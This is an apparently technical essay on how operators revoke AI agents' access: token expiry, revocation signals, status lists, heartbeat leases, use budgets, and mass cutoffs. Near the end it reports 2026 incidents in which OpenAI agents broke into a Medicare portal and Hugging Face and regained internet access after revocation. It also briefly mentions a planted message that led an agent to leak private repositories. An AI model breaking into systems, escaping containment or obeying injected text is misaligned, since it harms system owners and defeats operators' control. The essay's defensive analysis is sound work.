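Real loads would be higher. Renewing a five-minute token after four minutes raises the second figure to about 4,167, and using separate tokens for mail, files and calendar triples it. A few ordinary servers can sign that many tokens, but the issuer also has to check at each renewal that the grant is still valid, so its database of grants must handle that load too.

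*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes lending agents extra permissions for a limited time, with shorter limits for riskier ones. In its example, an agent may hold a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20. Holding a permission uses up a budget, so the agent has a reason to give it back early. Otherwise, the issuer withdraws it when the time runs out, without needing the agent's cooperation.

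Short lifetimes offer little protection when an agent can use a short-lived credential to get a longer-lived one. An agent with a five-minute token, for example, might use it to create an API key or start a 12-hour cloud session. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as an effective control only if the issuer's checks cover every use of the credential and some mechanism also covers derived credentials and work that services have already accepted.

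### When the issuer goes down

An agent that cannot renew its token loses access, whether or not anyone has revoked it. Suppose that every agent renews its token when m minutes are left, and that the issuer then goes down for D minutes. At the start of the outage, the tokens have between m and L minutes left, spread evenly. The share of honest agents without access by the end is

(D − m) / (L − m)

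if D is between m and L. No agent loses access in a shorter outage, and all of them do in a longer one.

| Length of outage | 60-minute tokens, renewed 5 minutes early | 5-minute tokens, renewed 1 minute early |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | None cut off | 50% cut off |
| 10 minutes | 9% | All |
| 30 minutes | 45% | All |

When the issuer comes back after a ten-minute outage, all one million agents with five-minute tokens need a new one at once. An issuer that can handle twice its normal load would need about two minutes to serve them, and longer if their programs keep retrying. Programs can ease the rush by waiting a random time before they try again.

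Services could accept expired tokens while the issuer is down, but a revoked agent would then keep its access too. An attacker who can block traffic to the issuer could use this rule to keep a revoked token working.

### Asking the issuer on every use

If services check every token with its issuer, revocation takes effect without waiting for the token to expire, but the load then depends on how often agents act. One million agents that each make a call every 10 seconds produce 100,000 lookups a second, 30 times the load of renewing five-minute tokens. An outage at the issuer also affects every agent immediately, because services don't accept any token without checking it first.

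Delegation adds more lookups. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, describe a travel agent called Atlas that passes parts of its permission to separate agents for flights and hotels. If the user revokes Atlas's permission, a booking service can find out by checking the flight agent's token, then the Atlas token it came from. This lets the user cut off any agent along with those it delegated to, but each extra level of delegation makes the check take longer.

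Subramanian and Sengupta think the time added by the lookup is acceptable in most cases because network access is available almost everywhere. That seems right for a flight booking, which takes seconds anyway. It is less convincing for an agent that reads thousands of records. A service that handles such agents might do the lookup only for actions that spend money or change data.

### Signals that the issuer sends out

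An issuer can instead tell services about a revocation when it happens, as Microsoft Entra does for Exchange and SharePoint. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that develops login standards, announced final specifications for sending such notices between companies. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as the end of a session. Services are meant to use these events to reduce the access of "human or robotic users" (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), which would include agents.

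Signals create little traffic because the issuer sends them only when something changes. Cutting off one agent takes one message to each service that accepts its tokens. Each service then has to store the message until the agent's last token expires, or it will start accepting that token again.

A signal usually arrives within seconds or minutes, but if it gets lost, the service keeps accepting the token until it expires. A service that has received no signals for a week cannot tell whether nothing happened or the connection broke. The framework lets it check its connection to the issuer by requesting a test message. That test would not have revealed the fault in Liu and colleagues' gateway experiment, where the receiver got the revocation but could not pass it on.

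A related draft lets an outside system order a revocation. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, describes a request that a company's identity system or security software sends to an issuer, naming a user by email address or another identifier. The sender doesn't need a copy of any token, unlike a program that uses the older OAuth revocation standard. The issuer must then:

- revoke all of the user's refresh tokens
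- invalidate the user's access tokens if it can, although the draft doesn't require this
- make the user log in again before it issues new tokens

The issuer's reply to a valid request means only that revocation has begun. Issuers that support the Shared Signals Framework may later send a CAEP event to confirm completion. An issuer that can't invalidate self-contained tokens may still reply that the request succeeded. If the sender mistypes the address, the issuer replies that it can't find the user, which is more helpful than the older standard's blanket success message.

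The request applies to a user, so using it to stop an agent that works under an employee's account would also cut off the employee until they log in again. Anyone who can send the request can lock people out of their accounts, so Parecki recommends giving the sender a credential that can do nothing else.

### Microsoft's 28-hour tokens

Once services receive signals, an issuer might decide that short token lifetimes are unnecessary. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and concluded that they made its products less reliable without removing the risk. It now issues tokens that last up to 28 hours for programs and services that support its signals, and says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Its account of the experiment contains no figures.

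The case against long-lived tokens is that the notices don't reach everywhere. According to Microsoft's documentation, the notices aren't supported for guest accounts, which companies often use for contractors, or for some versions of Office. ERNW also found in tests that few Microsoft services supported the notices and that Microsoft's own programs often didn't request tokens that respond to them.

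Microsoft issues 28-hour tokens only where both sides support the notices, so these gaps don't leave an agent with a long token that nobody can cancel. Elsewhere the old delay of an hour or so remains. The delay is longer when both sides support the notices but a notice fails to arrive.

Whether long tokens are better on average depends on how often notices get lost. Suppose a notice takes 5 minutes to work, and a share p of notices never arrive. A 28-hour token has 14 hours, or 840 minutes, left on average when an administrator revokes access. The average delay is then

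840p + 5(1 − p) minutes

An ordinary Entra token has about 38 minutes left on average when access is revoked. Long tokens stop working sooner on average if fewer than about 4 percent of revocation notices get lost. Microsoft doesn't publish the actual share. Even if it is tiny, long tokens raise the longest possible delay from 90 minutes to 28 hours, which matters more than the average to an operator facing a hostile agent.

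An issuer could also send notices and limit tokens to an hour. The notices would end most access within minutes, and the expiry would cover cases where a notice failed. But this would bring back the frequent renewals that Microsoft wanted to avoid.

### Published status lists

An issuer can publish a list that services download to check whether a token has been revoked. Each token has a number and a matching bit in the list, which the issuer changes from 0 to 1 when it revokes the token. A service keeps its copy of the list for a set time and looks up the number of each token it receives.

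A list covering one million tokens takes 125 kilobytes, and compression shrinks it further because almost every bit is 0. Traffic depends on how many services download the list, not on how often agents act. If 1,000 services each download it every five minutes, the issuer handles about three downloads a second. Downloading the whole list also keeps the issuer from learning which agent is using which service, which individual lookups would reveal.

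A revoked token can keep working for up to the time between publications of the revocation list plus the time a service keeps its copy. If the issuer publishes every minute and a service keeps each copy for five, that is about six minutes. If the service can't get a new list, it has to refuse everyone or rely on the old one. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts the delay at seconds to minutes while the connection works and treats it as unlimited when the service is cut off. The token's own expiry still applies, so a short lifetime limits the delay. It also keeps the list small, because expired tokens can be removed.

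Subramanian and Sengupta describe an alternative called a cryptographic accumulator. The issuer publishes one short value that stands for all valid tokens, and each agent attaches proof that its own token is included. The proof fails once the issuer has removed the token and the service has fetched the new value. Agents whose tokens are still valid then need new proofs, so they still depend on a connection to whoever supplies those proofs.

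### How websites came to use shorter certificates

Websites went through a similar change. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, and a browser can check that signature without contacting the authority. For years, browsers also checked with the authority whether it had revoked the certificate. These lookups slowed page loading and revealed to the authority which sites people visited.

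Certificate authorities also didn't always answer the lookups, and refusing to load a site each time would have broken much of the web, so browsers usually loaded the site anyway. An attacker who had a stolen certificate and controlled the victim's connection could therefore usually get past the check by blocking the lookup. Chrome dropped most of these lookups in 2012 and relied instead on a limited list of revoked certificates that Google sends to browsers.

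Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates to a large share of the web, turned off its lookup service for revoked certificates in August 2025. It now offers certificates that last about six days. Earlier in 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime of ordinary certificates in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

Short-lived web certificates show that very large numbers of computers can renew credentials automatically, and that expiry works even when an attacker blocks the network. They don't show that five-minute tokens would be as reliable. A site that renews a six-day certificate halfway through its life can survive a three-day outage at the authority that issues it, but an agent that renews a five-minute token one minute early can survive only a one-minute outage. Six days would also be far too long for an agent that can act every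 second. The web combines expiry with revocation, since browsers still receive lists of revoked certificates.

### Leases that lapse without a heartbeat

A lease is a permission that ends unless someone keeps extending it. Deochake, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, applies this to an agent that creates sub-agents:

1. The parent agent creates a key and a credential for each sub-agent.
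2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a short message containing the current time period. This is the heartbeat.
3. When a sub-agent calls a service, it signs a random number from the service with its own key and attaches a recent heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures and the heartbeat's age, using its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.

When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and every sub-agent soon fails the check. The longest delay is

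W = A + h + ε

where A is the greatest age of a heartbeat that the service accepts, h is the time between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, Deochake gives a worst case of 40 seconds. That is 90 times shorter than the life of a one-hour token, and 7.5 times shorter than the life of a five-minute one.

The service doesn't need to receive notice of the revocation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gateways that required heartbeats would have refused the agent despite the blocked link, once its last heartbeat became too old.

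Deochake tested the method on a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, and all of them lost access within the predicted time. In tests with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, the checks slowed tool calls by 0.71 percent. Each sub-agent receives about 17 bytes of heartbeats a second.

The main weakness is that a broken connection looks the same as a shutdown. If a parent can't reach its sub-agents for a minute, legitimate work stops. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by several routes, preparing some in advance, and allowing a grace period, and reports that these steps reduce wrongful refusals to 0.01 percent even when the network loses many messages. But the grace period and the prepared heartbeats would also let a revoked agent run for longer, so an operator has to include both when calculating the delay before revocation takes effect.

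A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can keep producing heartbeats after the operator stops the parent. Only a message to the services can then end the access, so Deochake keeps the key in protected hardware. The method also assumes that the operator can stop the parent. Since all sub-agents of one parent use the same heartbeats, stopping the heartbeats also cuts off the well-behaved sub-agents. If the parent withholds heartbeats from a single sub-agent, another sub-agent could pass them to it.

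### Credentials good for a fixed number of uses

Every limit so far is a length of time, so a faster agent can do more before its credential expires. An issuer can instead limit the number of actions by giving the agent a credential good for n uses. After the last use, the agent has to ask for a new credential, and the issuer refuses if the operator has revoked access.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proves that an agent whose credential allows n uses can use it at most n times after the operator revokes access, regardless of the agent's speed. If the agent had already used it k times, n − k uses remain.

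Parakhin, a data engineer at Okta, compared four strategies in a simulation that advances in time steps. One agent carries out 100 operations per step, and the operator revokes its access at the start:

| Strategy | Unauthorized operations | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate invalidation | 500 | The order takes 5 steps to arrive: 100 × 5 |
| Fixed lifetime | 6,000 | The credential lasts 60 steps: 100 × 60 |
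| Check on use | 2,400 | A check every 23 steps, plus 1 step of network delay: 100 × 24 |
| Use budget | 50 | The credential allows 50 uses |

All ten runs gave the same numbers because the agent worked at a constant speed and the simulation had no randomness, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real systems would behave. The ranking depends on the chosen settings. A five-step lifetime would have allowed 500 operations, the same as immediate invalidation, and a budget of 600 uses would have allowed more than either.

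"Check on use" is also a misleading name, since the agent's permission is checked only every 23 steps. A service that checked with the issuer before every operation would allow far fewer operations after revocation. Parakhin assumed a network delay of one step for check on use but five for immediate invalidation. With five steps for both, check on use would have allowed 2,800 operations.

The budget had less of an advantage in two other scenarios. In a simulated bank, ten agents each acted in about half the steps:

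| Strategy | Bank: average unauthorized operations | Sudden misbehavior: average unauthorized operations |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate invalidation | 14.9 | 108 |
| Fixed lifetime | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Check on use | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Use budget | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The fixed lifetime did well at the bank because the credentials had only 20 steps left when the operator revoked access. In the other scenario, five agents suddenly sped up and a monitoring program revoked their access. The lifetime did badly there because it was 3,000 steps, ten times as long as the simulation. Check on use did better than the budget because the agents checked every 10 steps. Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about 10 operations a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. This follows from the formula, and the results for slower agents don't contradict it.

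A budget applies to each credential separately, so an agent with ten credentials, each limited to 50 uses, can still carry out 500 actions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a person who wants one item and authorizes two purchasing agents. Each agent buys one, which is within its limit, and the person ends up with two. Copying an agent can have a similar effect. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to spend 100 units that produces two successors, which could spend 200 between them if each inherited the full limit. Zhu and Wang prevent this with a central ledger that divides the remaining budget among the successors.

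The service also has to count the uses itself, because a rogue agent could ignore its own counter and a thief with a copy of the credential would start from a separate one. If many servers accept the credential, they must share one counter, which takes about as much traffic as checking with the issuer every time. The issuer could avoid this by dividing the budget, for example by allowing 10 uses at each of five servers, but an agent that needed only one server would then run out after 10 of its 50 uses.

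The limit doesn't restrict how much harm each use can do. Parakhin acknowledges that a rogue agent could devote its remaining uses to the most damaging actions it can find. Unlike 50 price checks, 50 orders from the purchasing agent are harmful, so it would also need a payment cap.

A slow agent raises a different problem, because a 50-use credential that it uses once a day lasts for 50 days. An issuer can add an expiry time, and the most the agent can do with one credential after revocation is then

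min(n, r × L)

where r is the number of calls per second and L is the lifetime in seconds. With a budget of 50 and a five-minute lifetime, an agent that makes two calls a second reaches the budget first. An agent that makes one call every 10 seconds can make only 30 calls before the credential expires.

A smaller budget means more renewals. With 50 uses per credential, Parakhin counts one renewal for every 50 operations, an overhead of 2 percent, and with 10 uses the overhead is 10 percent. The load on the issuer therefore depends on how busy the agents are. Some of the designs compare as follows for one million agents, each making one call every 10 seconds:

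| Design | Longest delay after revocation | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 278 renewals a second |
| 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 3,333 renewals a second |
| 50-use credential | 500 seconds | 2,000 renewals a second |
| Lookup on every call | Until the issuer's records change | 100,000 lookups a second |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 100,000 heartbeats a second, sent by parent agents |

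The heartbeats don't burden the issuer, since each parent sends them only to its own sub-agents. The delays for the first three designs don't include the time the issuer's servers need to tell each other about a revocation.

### Binding a token to a key

AP2 ties a payment mandate to the agent's private key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. OAuth has a similar method, DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), for tokens. The agent signs each request with its key, and the service refuses the request if the signature doesn't match the key named in the token.

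An agent that has lost its permission still has its key, so it can keep sending requests with a valid token and a matching signature. Binding the token to the key lets the service confirm that the right agent is asking, but not that the agent still has permission.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists incidents that show the benefits and limits of binding credentials to keys that cannot leave a computer. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. Binding would have prevented the thieves from using those credentials elsewhere. In another 2025 case, a message planted in a public GitHub project caused an agent to read private projects and publish their contents. Binding would have made no difference there, because the agent used its own token.

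Binding can still help an operator if the agent doesn't control its own key. Ganesan proposes a separate program, the authenticator, that keeps the keys in protected hardware and signs requests for the agent. The authenticator destroys the keys when it receives a revocation message through the Shared Signals Framework. Since each request needs a new signature, the agent can no longer use its unexpired tokens. The operator can cut off the agent in one place without waiting for each service to learn of the revocation.

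This works only if the message reaches the authenticator. An attacker with full control of the computer could stop the program or cut its connection, and Ganesan's design does not try to protect against such attackers. The design is also untested, because Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

### What the standards adopted

OpenID Foundation members approved the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP in September 2025 by 85 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces. The website considers both more mature than most standards for agent identity. Google, IBM and Okta were among nine organizations that had demonstrated versions of them earlier that year, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals*. In October, companies tested whether their products worked together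 under the final specifications, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). A demonstration doesn't mean a company's customers have the feature switched on.

Other specifications are less settled:

| Design | Specification or proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed signals | Shared Signals Framework 1.0 and CAEP 1.0 | Final since September 2025 |
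| Common options for CAEP products | CAEP Interoperability Profile | Under revision since September 2026 |
| Order to revoke all of a user's tokens | Global Token Revocation | Draft expired in August 2026 |
| Published status lists | Token Status List | Still a draft in February 2026 |
| Heartbeats | Deochake's protocol | Research proposal |
| Use budgets | Suggested in an OpenID Foundation report of October 2025 | No specification appears to exist |

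The interoperability profile narrows the choices companies have when building CAEP products. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided on September 15 to change the profile and restart the review. Parecki submitted Global Token Revocation as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF never endorsed it.

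Drafts written for agents focus on how an agent proves who it is and what it may do. The Agent Authorization Profile, which Subramanian and Sengupta build on, adds limits and a record of delegation to signed OAuth tokens. Deochake notes that a proposal called Agentic JWT leaves revocation to token expiry by default, and that the IETF draft on agent authentication depends on the issuer being reachable. Parakhin cites the OpenID Foundation, which calls the problem of revoking permissions that agents pass along a chain without contacting the issuer "largely unsolved".

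MCP has a method for companies to manage agents' access centrally. According to Ganesan, the company's identity system decides which applications an agent may reach and helps issue its tokens. An administrator who removes the agent from that system can stop it from getting new tokens through it, but ending the agent's existing tokens would presumably also require a signal to the application.

Most agent tools don't yet use the kinds of credentials these designs apply to. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88 percent required credentials, 53 percent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth.

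## Revoking many agents at once in an emergency

A company that runs many agents may have to revoke access for all of them at once, perhaps because an attacker has got into their shared platform or a faulty update has reached every agent. Suppose a retailer runs 100 purchasing agents like the small firm's, each with its own mailbox access, and orders them all cut off at noon.

### The last token to expire

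Each agent holds a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes. If the agents renewed their tokens at unrelated times, the time left on them is spread evenly between 0 and 60 minutes. About half the tokens have expired by 12:30, but the retailer has to wait for the last one to expire.

The chance that a token with lifetime L has at most x minutes left is x/L. The chance that all N tokens have at most x minutes left is (x/L)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one lasts longer than x is 1 − (x/L)ᴺ. Adding up that chance over every x from 0 to L gives the average life of the last token, the formula used earlier for five sub-agents:

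∫₀ᴸ [1 − (x/L)ᴺ] dx = L − L/(N + 1) = L × N/(N + 1)

For the retailer's 100 tokens, that is 60 × 100/101, or 59.4 minutes.

| Tokens revoked together | Average life of the last one | Still working after 30 minutes | Still working after 55 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5 minutes | 5 | About 1 |
| 100 | 59.4 minutes | 50 | About 8 |
| 1,000 | 59.9 minutes | 500 | About 83 |

Adding more tokens barely lengthens the wait, which can't exceed L, but it increases the number of calls the agents can make in the meantime. If each of the retailer's agents makes a call every 10 seconds, together they can make about 18,000 calls after the revocation.

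The formula doesn't hold if the agents renew their tokens at the same time. If the retailer had restarted all of them at 11:50, every token would have lasted until 12:50. The result also changes if token lifetimes vary. Microsoft Entra tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes, and among 100 of them, the last to expire has about 84 minutes left on average.

Rare failures become likely when an operator revokes many credentials. If one revocation notice in a hundred gets lost, an operator who cuts off a single agent will probably not lose any, but one who cuts off 100 agents has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of losing at least one. With 1,000 agents on Microsoft's 28-hour tokens, about ten would miss the notice, and the last of those ten tokens would keep working for about 25 hours. These estimates assume that the losses are unrelated, but one broken link can block many notices at once, as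 it did for four gateways in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### What is still working, from seconds to months

Most of what the retailer's agents left behind outlasts their tokens. The table assumes the retailer has given every order it can by noon.

| Time after the order | What stops in this period | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Deleted AWS access keys and Google service account keys | Nobody |
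| Minutes | Deleted Google API keys; Entra tokens at services that receive notices | Nobody |
| Up to 90 minutes | Ordinary self-contained tokens | Nobody |
| Hours to about a day | Cloud sessions, a scheduler's retries, and 28-hour tokens whose notice got lost | An application's administrator, if it keeps its own login sessions |
| Days to two weeks | Approved card payments; messages waiting in queues | The shop, to release a payment; another company, if it owns the queue |
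| Weeks | Monthly subscriptions | The vendor or the bank |
| Months or years | Annual subscriptions; unused SEPA mandates, after 36 months | The vendor, the payee or the bank |
| No fixed end | Keys that nobody knew to delete; jobs under other identities; payment mandates without an expiry date | The owner of the account or job; the platform that holds the agent's private key |

For anything in the first three rows, the retailer can wait. For later rows, it increasingly needs help from people at other companies, who have their own working hours and priorities. If each of the 100 agents had signed up for three subscriptions, and each subscription took ten minutes to cancel, the cancellations alone would take 50 hours.

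### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, had to revoke many tokens belonging to Drift, its AI chat agent. Drift connected to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to SecurityWeek (2025), intruders were in Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and later copied customers' OAuth tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

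Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's advisory on the attack, give the dates that followed:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 8 to at least August 18 | Thieves use the tokens to export data from Salesforce |
| August 9 | They use other Drift tokens to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens; Salesforce removes Drift from its marketplace |
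| August 28 | Google confirms the theft of the mail tokens, revokes them and disables Drift's connection to Workspace |

The August 20 order covered every customer who had connected Drift to Salesforce, whether or not the thieves had used that customer's token. This was reasonable because nobody could be sure which tokens were safe.

But the order did not apply to tokens that Google had issued. Salesloft had indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were not affected, and the mail tokens stayed valid for eight more days. Larsen and colleagues report no use of them after August 9, so the delay may have done no harm.

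Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. Each customer had to replace the credentials in its own connected applications. The thieves had also searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and credentials for Snowflake, a cloud database service. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable any of these.

### Web certificates after Heartbleed

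A larger emergency began on April 7, 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites used to encrypt connections. The flaw let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain the private key for the site's certificate. Anyone with that key could pose as the site.

Site owners had to repair the software, get a certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked. Netcraft, which surveys websites, warned that revocation mattered even after the other two steps, because a thief could still use the old certificate.

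Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, found that three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, almost 27 percent of vulnerable certificates had been replaced and fewer than 13 percent had been revoked. Roughly half or more of the owners who got a new certificate therefore left the old one valid. Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers, thinks that many administrators did not understand the risk of doing so, and calls the system "ill prepared for handling mass revocations".

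The researchers also looked at Extended Validation certificates, for which the issuer checks the owner's identity more thoroughly. Weeks later, 67 percent of the vulnerable ones had not been replaced and 88 percent had not been revoked, according to a summary from Northeastern University. Their owners were somewhat quicker than others to get a new certificate but no better at revoking the old one.

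Revocations peaked at 3,900 an hour on the day of the announcement, according to Netcraft. By April 15 the total had passed 80,000, but the rate had dropped over the weekend. Zhang and colleagues note that a person typically has to decide to replace and revoke each certificate, and those people were off work. Akamai, whose network delivers other companies' websites, started late for a different reason. It believed its own patch had protected its customers, and planned to replace all their certificates only after it found a flaw in the patch.

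Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* explains that Chrome sometimes accepted revoked certificates because its list covered only the most important revocations.

The site owners had to clean up without knowing whether anyone had stolen their keys. Drift's customers were in much the same position, but the retailer already knows that something is wrong.

### The time before anyone could order a revocation

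In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the company's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament.

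| | OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | From May | From July 10 | June 19, Australian time |
| Discovery | Early signs in late May; security alert on July 19 | Between July 13 and 16 | OpenAI had it on record by August 12 |
| Notice | Public disclosure on July 21 | Hugging Face's own notice on July 16; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 | Email on September 10, read on September 11 |
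| Containment | Credentials revoked by July 8, but agents regained internet access that day; OpenAI began stopping test runs on July 19 | Affected credentials revoked by July 16 | Repairs under way by September 14; flaw confirmed on September 15 |

The Medicare case had the longest delay. Fifty-four days passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, 29 more before it sent the email, and another day and a half before the agency responsible for the portal read it. Confirming the flaw then took four days. About 95 percent of the 88 days had passed before the agency knew there was anything to contain.

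The agent had used no account or password, so the agency had no credential to revoke and had to close a hole in its server instead. Even if the agent had held an ordinary one-hour token, the time left before it expired would have added at most 0.05 percent to the delay.

OpenAI's email went to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized the late notice and said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public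 glare* (2026)). A notice sent when OpenAI recorded the breach would have saved up to 29 days, but shortening the first 54 would have required someone to notice the breach sooner.

Hugging Face was much faster because it detected the intrusion itself and revoked the affected credentials without waiting for the agents' operator. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked credentials by the time OpenAI asked it to.

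These incidents became public because they were serious, so discovery probably took longer in them than it typically does. A company that catches an agent within ten minutes has little reason to publish a timeline, and the wait for the agent's tokens to expire could then be most of the delay.

### Reaching every issuer

The retailer has no single list of its agents' credentials, and the agents may have signed up with some issuers on their own. The platform that runs the agents may have the best list. But if an attacker got in through that platform, the list may be incomplete or altered, so the retailer should keep a copy elsewhere.

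Each issuer also has its own page or command for revocation, and the draft for a shared one, Global Token Revocation, expired in August 2026. An operator with grants at 40 issuers has to carry out 40 separate procedures, preferably with an administrator login for each, tested beforehand.

Some issuers are in other countries. Noon in New York is the middle of the night in Sydney, and the Medicare email shows what can happen to a message that arrives at 2:42 a.m. An operator can withdraw its own grants at any hour if the issuer has an automatic procedure. If the agent got in without a grant, only the system's owner can shut it out, so the operator has to find someone who is awake and has the authority to do it. Public holidays and bank deadlines also differ between countries.

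Mass revocation can slow down the issuers too. After Heartbleed, ZDNet's *Internet slowed by Heartbleed identity crisis* reported more than 50,000 revocations on a single list from one certificate authority, and warned that replacing so many certificates would slow the internet in general. Agents add traffic because their programs keep trying after a refusal. Ten thousand agents with 60-minute tokens normally send an issuer about three renewals a second. If every one of them retries once a second after the cutoff, the issuer receives 10,000 requests a second, which can delay the operator's remaining revocation orders.

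People often share accounts with agents. If 500 employees have let agents use their accounts, revoking every session on those accounts also logs the employees out, possibly including those handling the emergency. They can log in again, but if the order also disabled the accounts, somebody has to restore each one. The retailer needs at least one administrator account that no agent has ever used and that the mass order does not affect.

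Restoring access can take longer than removing it. If the retailer has 5,000 automated connections and a person needs ten minutes to reapprove each one, the work takes more than 800 hours, or about 21 weeks for one person working full time. So GitHub's warning that recovery from a bulk deletion could take months is plausible for a large company.

### Cutting off too many agents or waiting too long

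When only some agents are misbehaving, the operator may not yet know which ones. It can cut off all the agents at once and stop legitimate work too, or let them all keep running while it finds the ones misbehaving.

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let q be the share of agents that are misbehaving, T the hours needed to identify them, and R the hours until honest agents are working again after a mass cutoff. Let h be the hourly cost of a misbehaving agent that keeps running and c the hourly cost of an honest agent that stands idle. Cutting off everyone is cheaper if

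q × h × T > (1 − q) × c × R

If 2 percent of the agents are misbehaving, identifying them takes 6 hours and recovery takes 48, revoking every agent at once is worthwhile only if each bad agent does at least about 390 times as much damage per hour as an idle honest one. If recovery takes 8 hours, the threshold falls to about 65 times. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a large fleet is not in itself a reason to hesitate.

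The model leaves out irreversible damage. One bad agent might delete a database in its first minute, and an average hourly cost doesn't capture that. The model also assumes that the operator can estimate q. After an attack on the agents' platform, the operator may know only that any or all of the agents could be compromised, which is a strong reason to revoke access for all of them.

An operator can avoid part of the dilemma by suspending credentials, where the issuer allows it, instead of deleting them. Agents that turn out to be honest can then resume work without new keys, which makes R much smaller. The operator could also immediately remove every agent's power to create credentials, spend or delete, while leaving them able to read. Read access can still be harmful, since the thieves in the Drift case did their damage by exporting data.

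Some agents do work that people depend on, such as sending a hospital's medication reminders. Exempting them from a mass revocation protects people who had nothing to do with the emergency. It may also speed up the decision to revoke the others, because an administrator who fears harming patients will hesitate to give the order.

The objection to exempting some agents is that an attack or a revoked agent's task can continue through them. An attacker who knows which agents are exempt will try to take over one of them first. If an exempt agent can create credentials, it can issue new ones to the revoked agents. An exempt agent can also use its own valid permission to carry out a task that a revoked agent passed to it. The list of exemptions also tends to grow, since every department can argue that its own agent is essential.

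The objection is strongest against exempting everything an agent can do. The hospital could instead exempt only the task of sending reminders, run from a separate account that can't create credentials, change its own schedule or accept work from other agents. The exemption would end after a few hours unless a named person renewed it. Better still, a simple program without an AI model, or a nurse with a printed list, could take over the reminders, so the agent would need no exemption. None of the incidents above tested such an arrangement.

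### The order of steps

The retailer has limited staff on the day, so the order in which it acts matters:

1. Block new grants.
2. Stop jobs.
3. Revoke credentials.
4. Chase payments.

Blocking new grants means stopping the agents from creating keys, sessions, schedules and further agents, and closing whatever route they used to get in. Otherwise the agents may replace credentials while the retailer is revoking them. OpenAI's first attempt at containment went wrong because its agents found another way to the internet on the day it finished revoking their credentials. Salesforce did better by removing Drift from its marketplace on the day the tokens stopped working, so no new customer could connect it from there. Before going further, the retailer should also save its lists of running tasks, sub-agents and payment mandates.

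Jobs come next because many run under other identities, so revoking an agent's credentials won't stop them. The retailer suspends the schedules and event triggers that the agents created, pauses the queues and ends the runs in progress. Suspending is better than deleting for now, since someone may need to see what a job was going to do. If the retailer can't block an agent from making new schedules, it has to revoke that agent's key before suspending its jobs, as the small firm did with its nightly job.

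With thousands of credentials to revoke, the retailer should begin with those that can be used to create others: administrator accounts, refresh tokens and keys that can create other keys. Next come credentials that allow spending or deletion, and then the rest. Ordinary access tokens don't need to be revoked separately if they expire within the hour and nobody can renew them. Starting with the issuer that has the longest list could leave the most dangerous credentials active until the evening, even if it looked like faster progress.

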